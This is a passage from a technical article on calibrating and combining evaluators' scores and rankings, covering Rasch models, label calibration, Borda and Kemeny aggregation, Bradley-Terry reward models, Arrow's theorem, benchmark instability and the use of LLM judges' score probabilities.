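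This assumption shrinks the correction when there is little evidence. If the proposals' qualities were known and an assessor's scores otherwise varied with a standard deviation of 1, the model would correct for *n/(n + 4)* of the assessor's average deviation after *n* proposals. An assessor who averaged one point below the others would get a correction of 0.2 points after one proposal and 0.5 after four. In practice the qualities are unknown, and if each assessor grades only one proposal, the model can't distinguish a strict assessor from a weak proposal. Heyard and colleagues say that the model should omit the assessor term in that case.

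The Swiss data are not a hard test of the correction because, according to Goldberg and colleagues, more than 91% of the possible reviewer-proposal pairs had scores. They add that a funder need not worry about miscalibration if every reviewer scores every proposal. That is true when reviewers differ only in severity, but not when some spread their scores more widely than others.

### The many-facet Rasch model

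On a short scale, such as 1 to 4, severity cannot be a constant number of points, because a lenient judge has little room to raise the score of an excellent answer. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, deals with this by predicting the probability of each rating. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use it in this form, with the terms here in a different order:

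*log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − τₖ*

*Pₖ* is the probability that the evaluator gives rating *k*, and *Pₖ₋₁* is the probability of the rating just below it. *θ* is the item's quality, *α* the evaluator's severity, *δ* the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion and *τₖ* the threshold for reaching category *k*. All four are on the same scale, measured in logits (units of log-odds).

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, the judge has a severity of 0.5 and the criterion has a difficulty of 0.2. The thresholds for reaching 2, 3 and 4 are −1, 0 and 1. The log-odds are 1.3 for a 2 rather than a 1, 0.3 for a 3 rather than a 2 and −0.7 for a 4 rather than a 3, which correspond to odds of 3.67, 1.35 and 0.497. Multiplying these odds in turn gives the four ratings relative weights of 1, 3.67, 4.95 and 2.46. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 8%, 30%, 41% and 20%, and an expected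 rating of 2.73.

A judge one logit more lenient has an expected rating of 3.39 for the same answer, which is 0.65 points higher. For an answer with a quality of 3, the two judges' expected ratings are 3.75 and 3.90, a difference of about 0.16. The model can therefore represent a constant difference in severity whose effect on ratings shrinks near the top of the scale, which subtracting each judge's mean cannot do. Like least-squares calibration, it needs enough shared items to link the evaluators when they have not all rated everything.

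*A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) notes that the basic model treats all judges as competent and lets only their passing rates differ. Other models add a term for discrimination, which is how sharply a judge's judgments change as quality changes.

Statisticians usually respond to poor fit by adding such terms. Users of Rasch models often refuse, because they want the gap in severity between two raters to stay the same for every item, as it does in the simple equation. If each rater had a separate slope, the gap would depend on the item's quality, and there would be no single severity to subtract. Sachdeva and Boudol therefore treat poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept being measured. If the judge in the example gave the answer a 1, the rating would be 1.73 points below the expected one. One rating that far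 off means little, but a pattern of them is a reason to investigate the judge.

Sachdeva and Boudol looked for patterns of this kind in nine language models' ratings of social media comments. The comments already had positions on a hatefulness scale derived from human ratings, and each model answered ten questions about every comment. All nine models labelled comments hateful more readily than the median human rater.

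But a single severity per model did not describe the ratings well. When Sachdeva and Boudol allowed severity to differ by question, 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question differed significantly from the model's overall severity. The models were more likely than expected to apply the general label "hate speech" and mostly less likely than expected to rate a comment as dehumanizing people or calling for violence or genocide. Correcting for a model's overall severity would therefore make some of its answers worse. Reversing the order of the ten questions also made four of the models significantly more severe.

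The differences between actual and expected ratings can also show which items are hard for a panel to rate. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted separate Rasch models to human and language-model ratings of 1,600 news summaries. For each summary and criterion, they averaged the absolute differences across raters. Between expert raters and the seven larger models on the panel, the rank correlation was 0.69 for estimated summary quality but only 0.09 for these average differences.

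The cases where the models' judgments were hardest to predict differed from those where the experts' were. In the full panel of 17 models, the problem was greatest for factual consistency. There, 75% of the models' cases had differences above their overall median, compared with 51% for the human raters. These figures could help decide which summaries to send to a person, but a large difference does not show which rater is right.

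### Calibrating against labels

The Rasch model has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every item's quality and every evaluator's severity leaves all the predicted ratings unchanged, so a panel of uniformly harsh evaluators looks the same as a panel of fair evaluators rating worse items. Setting the zero requires an anchor, which is an outside measurement of quality such as a human mark or a verified answer.

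The simplest method is to collect labels for some items and fit a line, *label = a + b·y*, to each evaluator's scores. Suppose past labels, on a scale from 0 to 100, gave the line *label = 5y* for judge B. Q's score of 8 becomes 40, and R, S and P get 35, 20 and 5. If the pass mark is 50, all four answers fail, even though Q's z-score from B is 1.10. Q's 40 also does not depend on which other answers B scored that day, a property that no conversion based only on the panel's own scores can have.

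Isotonic regression replaces the line with the best-fitting step function that never decreases. Suppose four labelled answers, in increasing order of a judge's scores, have labels of 30, 70, 80 and 40. The 80 comes before the 40, so the method averages them to 60. The 70 is now higher than the 60 that follows it, so the method averages all three labels to 63.3. The fitted values are 30, 63.3, 63.3 and 63.3, so the labels support only one distinction among the judge's four scores. Isotonic regression can correct any increasing miscalibration function, but with few labels the steps may reflect chance.

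Neither method can add information that the scores lack. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) compared GPT-4.1-nano's scores for 480 responses with GPT-5's scores, which served as the trusted labels, and found a correlation of 0.39. The raw scores predicted the labels slightly less accurately than giving every response the average label would have. The best line, calculated from the reported means, standard deviations and correlation, is about *0.19 + 0.67y*, and it explains only 15% of the variance in the labels. GPT-4.1-nano gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the responses. The line converts all of those scores to 0.76, and any other function of the score would also give those responses identical values.

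Sunkavalli measured how many labels are worth collecting. Without calibration, the models' marks had a typical error (root mean square) of 191 points out of 1000 on essays held back from the calibration. The remaining errors were:

| Calibration | Labelled essays | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 10 | 167 |
| Constant offset | 30 | 162 |
| Constant offset | 100 | 160 |
| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
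| Quantile mapping | 100 | 178 |

With a constant offset, ten labels gave about three-quarters of the improvement that 100 gave. Most of the remaining error comes from disagreement about particular essays, so estimating the offset more precisely does little to improve any single mark.

Error in the offset matters much more for an average over many essays. The offset has a standard error of roughly 160/√*n* points, where *n* is the number of labels, so with ten labels a whole cohort's scores can easily be 50 points too high or too low. Getting the average level within 20 points with 95% confidence takes about 250 labels.

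Sunkavalli attributes the poor result for quantile mapping to overfitting, but judging by the reported figures, the method would probably have done about as badly with unlimited labels. The human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 and an average correlation of about 0.52 with the models' marks. Quantile mapping gives the models' marks the same mean and standard deviation as the human marks, so with that correlation the typical difference between them will be 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.52)), or about 176. A fitted line should have a typical error of 180 × √(1 − 0.52²), or about 154. Both are close to what Sunkavalli found.

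The line has a lower error because it pulls uncertain marks towards the average. Its output has only about half the spread of the human marks, so very high and very low marks become too rare. Quantile mapping keeps the spread, which can be useful when applying a pass mark. For the most severe cheap model, with a pass mark of 600, the line wrongly failed 10% of all essays and wrongly passed 16%. Quantile mapping wrongly failed 14% and wrongly passed 14%, so it made slightly more mistakes but passed about the right number of essays. Sunkavalli concludes that no model on the panel was fit to make pass-or-fail decisions alone, even after calibration.

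Calibration has to be repeated when the evaluator changes. Sunkavalli calibrated Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately, on 100 essays each. On average, this removed the 133-point gap between them, and the error in a single calibration was usually within 13 points.

Labels also reflect how strict the labellers were, and calibration passes that strictness on to the model. Sunkavalli cites Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), who use the many-facet Rasch model to correct human labels for rater effects in AI pipelines. This correction can put strict and lenient labellers on one scale, but if all of them are too strict, the calibrated model will be too strict as well.

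## Combining ranks and win rates

Calibration needs labels, shared items or an assumption about the items each evaluator saw. If every evaluator has judged every item and scores better items higher, an analyst can avoid that work by discarding the scales and combining only the orders. In the running example, the common rules for doing this all produce the order Q, R, P, S:

| Answer | Ranks from A, B, C | Mean rank | Borda count | Win rate | Majority contests won | Bradley-Terry strength |
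|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 4, 3 | 2.67 | 4 | 4/9 | 1 | −0.16 |
| Q | 2, 1, 2 | **1.67** | **7** | **7/9** | **3** | **1.12** |
| R | 3, 2, 1 | 2.00 | 6 | 6/9 | 2 | 0.68 |
| S | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 | 1 | 1/9 | 0 | −1.64 |

### Mean rank, Borda count and win rate

With complete rankings, the mean rank, the Borda count and the win rate are linear rescalings of one another, so they put the items in the same order. With *n* items, an item's win rate is *(n − mean rank) / (n − 1)*. For Q, this is (4 − 1.67)/3, or 7/9. A tie counts as half a win for each item. Many benchmarks report a mean win rate calculated this way, with test tasks in place of evaluators and AI models in place of answers.

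These averages hide disagreements between evaluators. P's win rate of 4/9 is close to the 1/2 it would get if every evaluator placed it in the middle, but A ranks it first and B ranks it last. Anyone looking for unreliable judgments has to check the separate rankings.

### Majority contests and Kemeny rankings

Another approach is to compare the answers two at a time and see which one most evaluators prefer. Q beats each of the other three, which makes it the Condorcet winner. R beats P and S, and P beats S, so the results form a consistent ranking: Q, R, P, S.

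Majority preferences between pairs can form a cycle even when every evaluator's ranking is consistent. If C had given P 2.5 instead of 1.5, C's order would be R, P, Q, S. P would then beat Q, Q would beat R and R would beat P, each by two to one.

Such cycles occur in real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treat accuracy, running time and output length as voters ranking language models. On a set of logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. They found a cycle in 51 of 57 subjects by searching through combinations of metrics, so the result doesn't show how often an analyst would meet one.

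Several rules still give a result when there is a cycle. The Copeland rule ranks items by the number of majority contests they win minus the number they lose. The minimax rule picks the item whose worst defeat is smallest. The Kemeny rule, which *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) describes as perhaps the most prominent, picks the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements, added up across all evaluators.

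In the original example, A disagrees with the order Q, R, P, S about the pairs P–Q and P–R. B disagrees about P–S, and C disagrees about Q–R. That makes four disagreements out of a possible 18. The order by summed z-scores (R, Q, P, S) has five, and the order by raw means (P, Q, R, S) has six. When majority contests produce a complete order without ties, that order is always the Kemeny ranking.

With C's changed score, three orders tie at five disagreements each: P, Q, R, S; Q, R, P, S; and R, P, Q, S. Each order has a different winner, so the winner under the Kemeny rule depends on the tie-break.

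The Kemeny rule can also be slow to compute. Four items have 24 possible orders, but 20 items have more than two quintillion, and no known method finds the best order quickly in every case. Rofin and colleagues left the rule out of their comparison for this reason. Computing time hardly matters for a short list of answers. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) had language models rank one another's answers to each question and tried several rules for combining the rankings. Kemeny rankings agreed with human rankings best and most consistently.

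### Fitting a Bradley-Terry model

Win rates are hard to compare when items have faced different opponents. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by giving each item *i* a latent strength *θᵢ* and setting

*Pr(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))*

If *wᵢⱼ* is the number of times *i* beat *j*, the log-likelihood is the sum of *wᵢⱼ · log Pr(i beats j)* over all ordered pairs. The analyst chooses the strengths that maximise it. The log-likelihood depends only on differences between strengths, so the strengths in the table are shifted to average zero.

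At the maximum, each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The fitted strengths give Q a 61% chance against R, 78% against P and 94% against S. With three comparisons against each opponent, that predicts seven wins, which is what Q has.

Now suppose that evaluators have compared only some pairs. Q has faced only R and won two of three comparisons. R has beaten S in nine of ten. A new answer, V, has faced only S and won three of four. V's win rate of 75% is higher than Q's 67%, but V's only opponent was weak. In a Bradley-Terry model, the odds along the chain are 2 for Q over R, 9 for R over S and 1/3 for S over V. Multiplying them gives odds of 6 to 1 that Q beats V, a probability of 86%.

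That estimate depends heavily on the single link between R and S. If R had won eight of the ten instead of nine, the probability would fall to 73%. If R had won all ten, the likelihood would keep rising as the gap grew, with no finite solution. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) warns that estimates may be unstable when comparisons are sparse or poorly connected. A common remedy is to add a penalty for large strengths, which guarantees a finite answer.

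The model can use either yes-or-no outcomes or probabilities. If *p* is the recorded probability that *i* is better, the pair contributes

*p · log Pr(i beats j) + (1 − p) · log Pr(j beats i)*

When an evaluator only names a winner, *p* is 1 or 0. When many people have voted on a pair, *p* can be the share who chose *i*. When a language model outputs 70% confidence in *i*, *p* can be 0.7. Three votes that split two to one have the same effect as *p* = 2/3 counted three times, so a vote share can replace the individual votes if it is counted once per vote.

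A judge's stated confidence needs more care because it brings back the problem of miscalibrated scales. With two items and one judge, a confidence of 70% gives a fitted gap of 0.85, and 99% gives 4.60. If the judge is overconfident, its yes-or-no verdicts may be safer, provided there are enough of them to show how often each item wins.

Replacing several people's votes on a pair with the majority verdict loses information. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that many developers do this before training a reward model because they regard the minority votes as noise. It also changes the rule that the training applies, since a Bradley-Terry model fitted to majority verdicts ranks items as the Copeland rule does.

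### What the fit does when people disagree

Developers usually train reward models by maximising the Bradley-Terry likelihood of many people's comparisons, without recording who made each one. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each item has one strength and that all disagreement is noise around it. If people want different things, that assumption is false, and the fitted strengths need a different interpretation.

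Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fit then gives one item a higher strength than another if and only if the first has a higher Borda count. They define an item's Borda count as its average probability of winning against the other items, which makes it a win rate.

At the Bradley-Terry model's best fit, each item's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. If all items face the same mix of opponents, with a comparison of an item with itself counted as a tie, the predicted win rate is the same increasing function of strength for every item. A higher win rate therefore always goes with a higher strength, even if people's choices don't follow the model. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, although he and several later authors assumed the model was true.

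The theorem requires unlimited comparisons and pairs drawn uniformly at random. Halpern and colleagues relax the second condition by letting developers draw both responses from any one distribution. The Borda count then measures wins against a typical draw from that distribution, so common styles of answer count more often as opponents. When items face different opponents, the fitted order can reverse the order of the win rates, as in the example of Q and V. The fit must also be free to give each item any strength. A real reward model computes its scores from the text and has seen few comparisons for any one prompt, so it matches the Borda order only approximately.

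LMArena, a website where people vote on pairs of language models' answers, chooses its pairs adaptively. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues report in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that LMArena divides each vote's weight by the probability of choosing that pair. With enough votes, this has the same effect as choosing pairs uniformly at random, so the theorem should apply to LMArena's rankings too.

### Mild majorities and strong minorities

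Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. But the information matters a great deal to the few low-income users.

Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the benefit to each of eight users by 1 point and raises it for each of two users by 20 points. On average, users gain 3.2 points. But the answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, so its fitted strength is 1.39 below that of the answer that omits it. A chatbot trained with a reward model fitted to those comparisons would learn to leave the grant out.

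If the two users gained only 2 points each, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4 points, and omitting the grant would be right by that standard. All ten users would still make the same choices, so no method could distinguish the two cases using only the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone, however many there are.

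The Borda count can also be written as an average of percentiles, where an item's percentile for each evaluator is the share of the other items that the evaluator ranks below it. Q's percentiles are 2/3, 1 and 2/3, which average 7/9. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to everyone's comparisons therefore gives the same order as mapping each evaluator's scores to evenly spaced percentiles and adding them up, and loses the same information about how strongly each evaluator feels. Losing this information can also be useful, because evaluators gain nothing by exaggerating if only the order counts, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

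When disagreement is only noise with the same distribution for every item, the Borda order and the order by average benefit are the same under mild conditions. The two orders can differ when some items divide people. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave items values from 0 to 1, but made each item above 0.8 worth either twice its value or nothing, with equal probability. These divisive items had the highest averages, but their Borda counts were between 0.45 and 0.55, about the same as those of ordinary items worth about 0.4. The fitted model closely followed the Borda counts. Halpern and colleagues describe this behaviour as favouring compromise answers, and mention the classic complaint that it favours bland ones.

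Siththaranjan and colleagues also used a real dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52% of the prompts, a model trained only on harmlessness did so for 4%, and a model trained on both halves did so for 25%. They connect the 25% with the Borda rule, but any single score trained on both goals would have to compromise between them.

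Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. In one version, the response explained 89% of the variance in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. A drop like this can show that annotators applied different standards, even when nobody recorded who they were or what instructions they had.

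Comparisons can also fail to show who disagrees with whom. Haghtalab and colleagues construct two populations that choose between six models, *a* to *f*. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from *a* to *f* and 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, people are split among ten different rankings. Every pair splits 60–40 the same way in both populations, so a Bradley-Terry fit puts *a*, *b* and *c* on top in both. Those three include everyone's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three least favourite models of 40% of people, whose favourite comes last. The populations can be told apart only by knowing which votes came from the same person. Some Bradley-Terry models use this information to estimate separate parameters for each evaluator.

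### Arrow's theorem and irrelevant alternatives

Suppose there are at least three items and a finite number of evaluators, at least two. A rule must turn every possible combination of their rankings, ties included, into one complete and consistent ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Weak Pareto: if every evaluator ranks X above Y, the combined ranking puts X above Y.
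- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every evaluator orders X and Y the same way in two sets of rankings, the combined ranking orders X and Y the same way in both.
- Non-dictatorship: no single evaluator's strict preferences always become the combined ranking's preferences, whatever the others think.

The mean win rate always produces a ranking, because it gives each item a number. It respects unanimity, since an item that every evaluator ranks above another wins more comparisons. It also has no dictator, so the condition it fails must be independence.

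In the running example, suppose someone adds T and U, two slightly worse versions of R. All three evaluators rank them directly below R, so the orders become P, Q, R, T, U, S for A; Q, R, T, U, S, P for B; and R, T, U, Q, P, S for C. Each evaluator still orders Q and R as before. But each new answer gives R three points, one from each evaluator, and gives Q only two, because C ranks the new answer above Q. R now wins the Borda count by 12 to 11.

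A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the votes would also put R first. One fitted to majority verdicts would keep Q first, because Q still beats every other answer by at least two to one. Rofin and colleagues measured the same difference by starting with two systems from a benchmark, adding others one at a time and counting how often an addition changed the existing order. On GLUE, the order changed 8.0 times on average under the Borda rule and 2.8 times under the Copeland rule. On its successor, SuperGLUE, the averages were 5.4 and 0.9. Part of the Copeland rule's advantage may come from ties, since it left six systems tied on GLUE and the Borda rule left none.

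### How unstable are real benchmarks?

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) divides benchmarks into two kinds. Cardinal benchmarks average numerical scores across tasks. Ordinal benchmarks rank the models on each task and combine the ranks, usually as a mean win rate. Arrow's theorem applies only to ordinal benchmarks, but cardinal ones have the scale problem that let A dominate the raw mean.

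They define diversity, or how much tasks disagree, as one minus Kendall's coefficient of concordance. Diversity is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 when the rankings are unrelated. For A, B and C it would be 0.53.

To measure sensitivity, they searched for the change that would most disturb the overall ranking without changing the models' relative performance on each task. For cardinal benchmarks, they replaced some of a task's correct labels with random ones. In expectation, this shrinks the gaps between models' scores without reordering them, much like dividing A's scores by five. For ordinal benchmarks, they ranked the top fifth of the models on their own, then added whichever of the remaining models would most change the order of that top fifth.

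OpenLLM, a leaderboard of openly available models, had a diversity of 0.82, and the search reversed the order of 54% of its model pairs. On GLUE, which had a diversity of 0.16, it reversed 11%. Diversity and the share of reversed pairs correlated at 0.96 for cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 for ordinal ones. On more than half of the ordinal benchmarks, a top model moved by at least half the available places.

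These are worst cases. The search could randomise 99% or more of a task's labels, which nearly removes the task. When it had to keep at least half of the labels in each task, it reversed 13% of OpenLLM's pairs. But the search is approximate and may have missed larger disturbances. The trade-off has been observed but not proved. It makes sense, though, because if all tasks agree, neither reweighting them nor adding models can change the order.

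### The case of HELM

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmark collection from Stanford University, originally ranked models by mean win rate over 16 groups of tests. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2024) called that measure "unreliable and gameable". The two leading models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere's XXL, swapped places depending on whether the comparison included Cohere's weaker Medium model.

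This is the same effect as adding T and U to the running example. A smaller version of a model tends to have the same strengths and weaknesses as the larger one but do slightly worse at everything. The larger version then beats it on every test, while rivals beat it on only some. Companies often release a model in several sizes, so the effect can arise even when no one is trying to manipulate the ranking.

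The choice of tests was also a major source of instability, even when the list of models stayed the same. Under mean win rates, the top two models changed places 22% of the time when the researchers resampled the 16 groups of tests, and 14% of the time when they treated every dataset separately.

At least one newer HELM leaderboard, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), instead reports each model's mean score over seven benchmarks. Adding a model can't change the order of two others by mean score, but the benchmark with the widest spread of scores now has the most influence. HELM as a whole entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into numerical vectors, has moved from scores to ranks. Zhang and Hardt classed it as cardinal in 2024, and Gordienko and colleagues now list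 it among the benchmarks that use the Borda count.

### When majority voting works

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must handle every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues argue that this is unreasonable for benchmarks, because metrics behave in systematic ways and many combinations never occur. Majority contests always satisfy independence, since the contest between Q and R depends only on how evaluators order those two. They can produce cycles, but some patterns in the rankings prevent this.

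The best-known pattern is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the items can be arranged in a single line so that each evaluator ranks items lower the further they are from its top-ranked item in either direction. For example, language models might be ordered by size, with a speed metric ranking small models highest and an accuracy metric ranking large models highest. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that majority contests never form a cycle when the rankings are single-peaked and the number of evaluators is odd.

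The rankings of A, B and C are single-peaked on the line S, R, Q, P, and their favourites are P, Q and R respectively. Q, the middle favourite, must win, because A and B prefer it to anything on its left, and B and C prefer it to anything on its right. If C's score for P is raised to 2.5, the rankings are no longer single-peaked on any line. Each of P, Q and R is then some evaluator's last choice among the three, so none of them can be placed between the other two.

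Gordienko and colleagues checked how often real benchmark data have this structure. They used HELM's results on 57 subjects and combined 83 groups of models with 42 sets of three to six metrics:

| Metrics included | Combinations | Single-peaked on all 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 415 | 99.0% |
| At least one efficiency metric | 3,071 | 33.1% |
| All combinations | 3,486 | 40.9% |

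The 99% is less impressive than it looks, because the four accuracy metrics all check, in slightly different ways, whether the model's answer matches the correct one. They agree so closely that there is little need to combine them. The condition was also less common in larger groups of models, and 60 of the 83 groups were random sets of only three to five models.

Single-peakedness is sufficient but not necessary for a consistent majority order. Across all combinations and subjects, majority contests gave a consistent order 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the rankings were single-peaked in 39.79% of cases, but the majority order was consistent in 80.84%.

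This fits Zhang and Hardt's results better than the two papers' titles suggest. Gordienko and colleagues found that all the helpful patterns were more common when the metrics' rankings were more similar, which is when Zhang and Hardt found benchmarks to be stable. A consistent order can still depend on the choice of test questions. When Gordienko and colleagues resampled the questions, the original winner still beat every other model 87.1% of the time, but the complete order stayed the same only 75.6% of the time.

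They recommend testing the majority contests before choosing a rule. If the contests give a consistent order, the analyst reports it. If they don't, but one item beats all the others, the analyst reports that item. Otherwise, the analyst reports the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, and chooses within the group by whatever matters most for the application. With C's changed score, that group is P, Q and R, leaving out only S. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, 40 of 80 datasets gave a consistent order, another 21 had a single model that beat the rest, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a group that left out at least one model.

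## What ranks and rounded scores discard

Wang and Shah proved that the gaps between scores are informative even when every evaluator's scale is arbitrary, but the advantage of using the gaps can be extremely small.

### Two reviewers who each see one item

The simplest case has two items and two reviewers. Each reviewer scores a different item, assigned at random. Nobody has ranked one item against the other, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess which item is better, and it is right half the time. An adversary may choose the quality of both items and both miscalibration functions, as long as the functions are increasing.

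Picking the item with the higher score does no better against such an adversary. A and B both prefer Q to R. Suppose that Q really is better and that each judge sees only one of the two answers:

| Assignment | A's score | B's score | Higher score | Chance of picking Q under Wang and Shah's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sees Q, B sees R | 60 | 7 | Q | 99.07% |
| A sees R, B sees Q | 50 | 8 | R | 1.16% |

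Evaluator A's score is higher in both cases, so from the higher score we learn only which answer A evaluated. Choosing the answer with the higher score is right in one of the two equally likely assignments.

A rule that sometimes picks the item with the lower score doesn't help. Suppose it prefers B's item when A gives a 60 and B gives a 7. The adversary can then choose two judges who would both give the better item 60 and the worse one 7. The rule is wrong whenever A sees the better item, which happens half the time. Wang and Shah conclude that no deterministic rule, meaning one that always gives the same answer for the same scores and assignment, can beat guessing under every miscalibration.

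A randomized rule can beat a coin flip. If the scores differ by *d*, Wang and Shah's rule picks the higher-scoring item with probability *(1 + w(d))/2*, where *w* is any strictly increasing function with values in [0, 1), such as *d/(1 + d)*. The rule therefore favours the higher score slightly more strongly when the gap is 53 than when it is 42. With *w(d) = d/(1 + d)*, it picks Q 50.12% of the time, averaged over the two assignments in the table.

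The proof resembles Thomas Cover's solution to the two-envelope problem. Two envelopes contain different numbers, and a player opens one at random and guesses whether its number is the larger. In Cover's solution, the player draws a random number from a distribution that covers the whole number line and guesses "larger" if the opened number exceeds it. If the random number falls between the numbers in the envelopes, the guess is always right. Otherwise it is right half the time. The first case always has some probability, so the player wins more than half the time.

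For the two judges, the hidden numbers are the two possible values of A's score minus B's. The difference is 53 if A judged the better answer and 42 if A judged the worse one. It is always larger in the first case, because giving A the better answer raises A's score and lowers B's. Let *g(d)* be the probability that the rule picks A's answer when A's score is *d* points above B's. The rule is right with probability *½[g(53) + 1 − g(42)]*, which exceeds ½ because *g* increases with *d*.

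### How little the guarantee gives

The theorem guarantees an advantage over guessing, but for any *w* the adversary can make that advantage arbitrarily small. Using *d/(50 + d)* as *w* would raise the 50.12% to 51.5%, but choosing a good *w* requires some idea of the scales.

With more reviewers, Wang and Shah pair them up, apply the rule to each pair and take a majority vote. If the rule is right 50.12% of the time on each pair, the vote would need about 11,000 pairs to be right 60% of the time. Unlike this vote, comparing the items' mean or median scores isn't guaranteed to beat chance. Wang and Shah construct biases under which both methods are right only half the time, however many reviewers there are.

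The rule also extends to longer lists, where each reviewer scores two items and the resulting comparisons leave part of the order undecided. It uses scores from different reviewers to settle some of the undecided neighbouring pairs. If every order was equally likely beforehand, the rule recovers the complete order more often than any method that uses only the rankings.

This protection reduces accuracy when the scores are trustworthy. In a simulation with perfectly calibrated reviewers, picking the higher score was always right, while the randomized rule was right only a little over 60% of the time. When one reviewer added 1 to qualities that ranged from 0 to 1, the randomized rule was right about 55% of the time. A conference chair who used the rule would also have to explain why a paper lost to a lower-scoring one by chance.

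Using only ranks is a good approximation when the evaluators' scales are completely unknown, but this is rarely the case. If the scales are roughly linear, a linear correction makes much better use of the gaps between scores.

### Ranks and scores in search engines

Search engineers have long had to choose between ranks and scores when combining results from several retrieval systems. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009) reported in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods* that reciprocal rank fusion, a simple rank-based method, beat both a method based on majority contests and every system it combined. It gives a document *1/(η + rank)* points from each system, usually with *η* = 60. At that setting, the differences in points between successive top ranks are almost equal, so on a short list the method behaves much like the Borda count. Reciprocal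 rank fusion orders the four answers Q, R, P, S.

Later evidence favoured scores over ranks. In *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022) combined keyword search with search by meaning on nine datasets. Contrary to an earlier study, a weighted sum of normalized scores beat reciprocal rank fusion, which they attribute to ranks discarding the distances between scores. Their main comparison gave the weighted sum some advantage, because they tuned its weight but left reciprocal rank fusion's constant, *η*, at 60. But they found that tuned versions of reciprocal rank fusion worked poorly on new kinds of data, while a handful of labelled queries was enough to tune the weighted sum.

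The choice between z-scores and min-max scaling mattered little. For any one query, switching between them has the same effect as changing the systems' weights. Search suits scores because every system can score every candidate document. Engineers still try both combining scores and combining ranks. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes a biomedical search system whose developers tested both for the first round of results, and used reciprocal rank fusion mainly to combine later rankings.

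### The probabilities behind a written score

A language model's written score is itself a simplification. Before writing a number, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, or unit of text. Suppose B is a language model that gives Q an 8 with probability 55% and a 7 with probability 45%, and gives R the same two scores with the probabilities reversed. If B writes the most likely score each time, Q gets 8 and R gets 7. The means of the two distributions are 7.55 and 7.45, so rounding has turned a difference of 0.1 into a full point. Rounding can also hide a difference, since two answers can both get an 8 even if the second most likely score was 7 for one and 9 for the other.

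*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of the judgment distribution with its most likely value, or mode, for four judges on two sets of human-labelled pairs. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. On RewardBench, when the judges scored each response separately without first explaining their reasoning, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

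Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs. A tie counts as half right, and the mean chose correctly on 72% of those pairs, which adds 3.7 of the 4.0 points. Llama's scores tied on 35% of pairs, and breaking those ties accounts for 6.7 of its 7.1 points. Replacing the 9-point scale with a 99-point one reduced Llama's ties to 24% but increased GPT-4o's to 20%, so a finer scale is not a dependable substitute for taking the mean.

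Judges that explain their reasoning before scoring gain less from the mean, because the explanation largely determines the score before they write it. With an explanation, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%, and the mean's advantage on RewardBench fell from 4.0 points to 2.3. For Llama, the advantage fell from 7.1 points to 3.1.

The same approach works for yes-or-no verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", since the verdict alone leaves many answers tied. This requires access to the model's probabilities, and one commercial service provides them for only the 20 most likely tokens. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) points out another complication: when scores span several tokens, as on a scale from 0 to 100, the most likely first token may not be the start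 of the most likely number.

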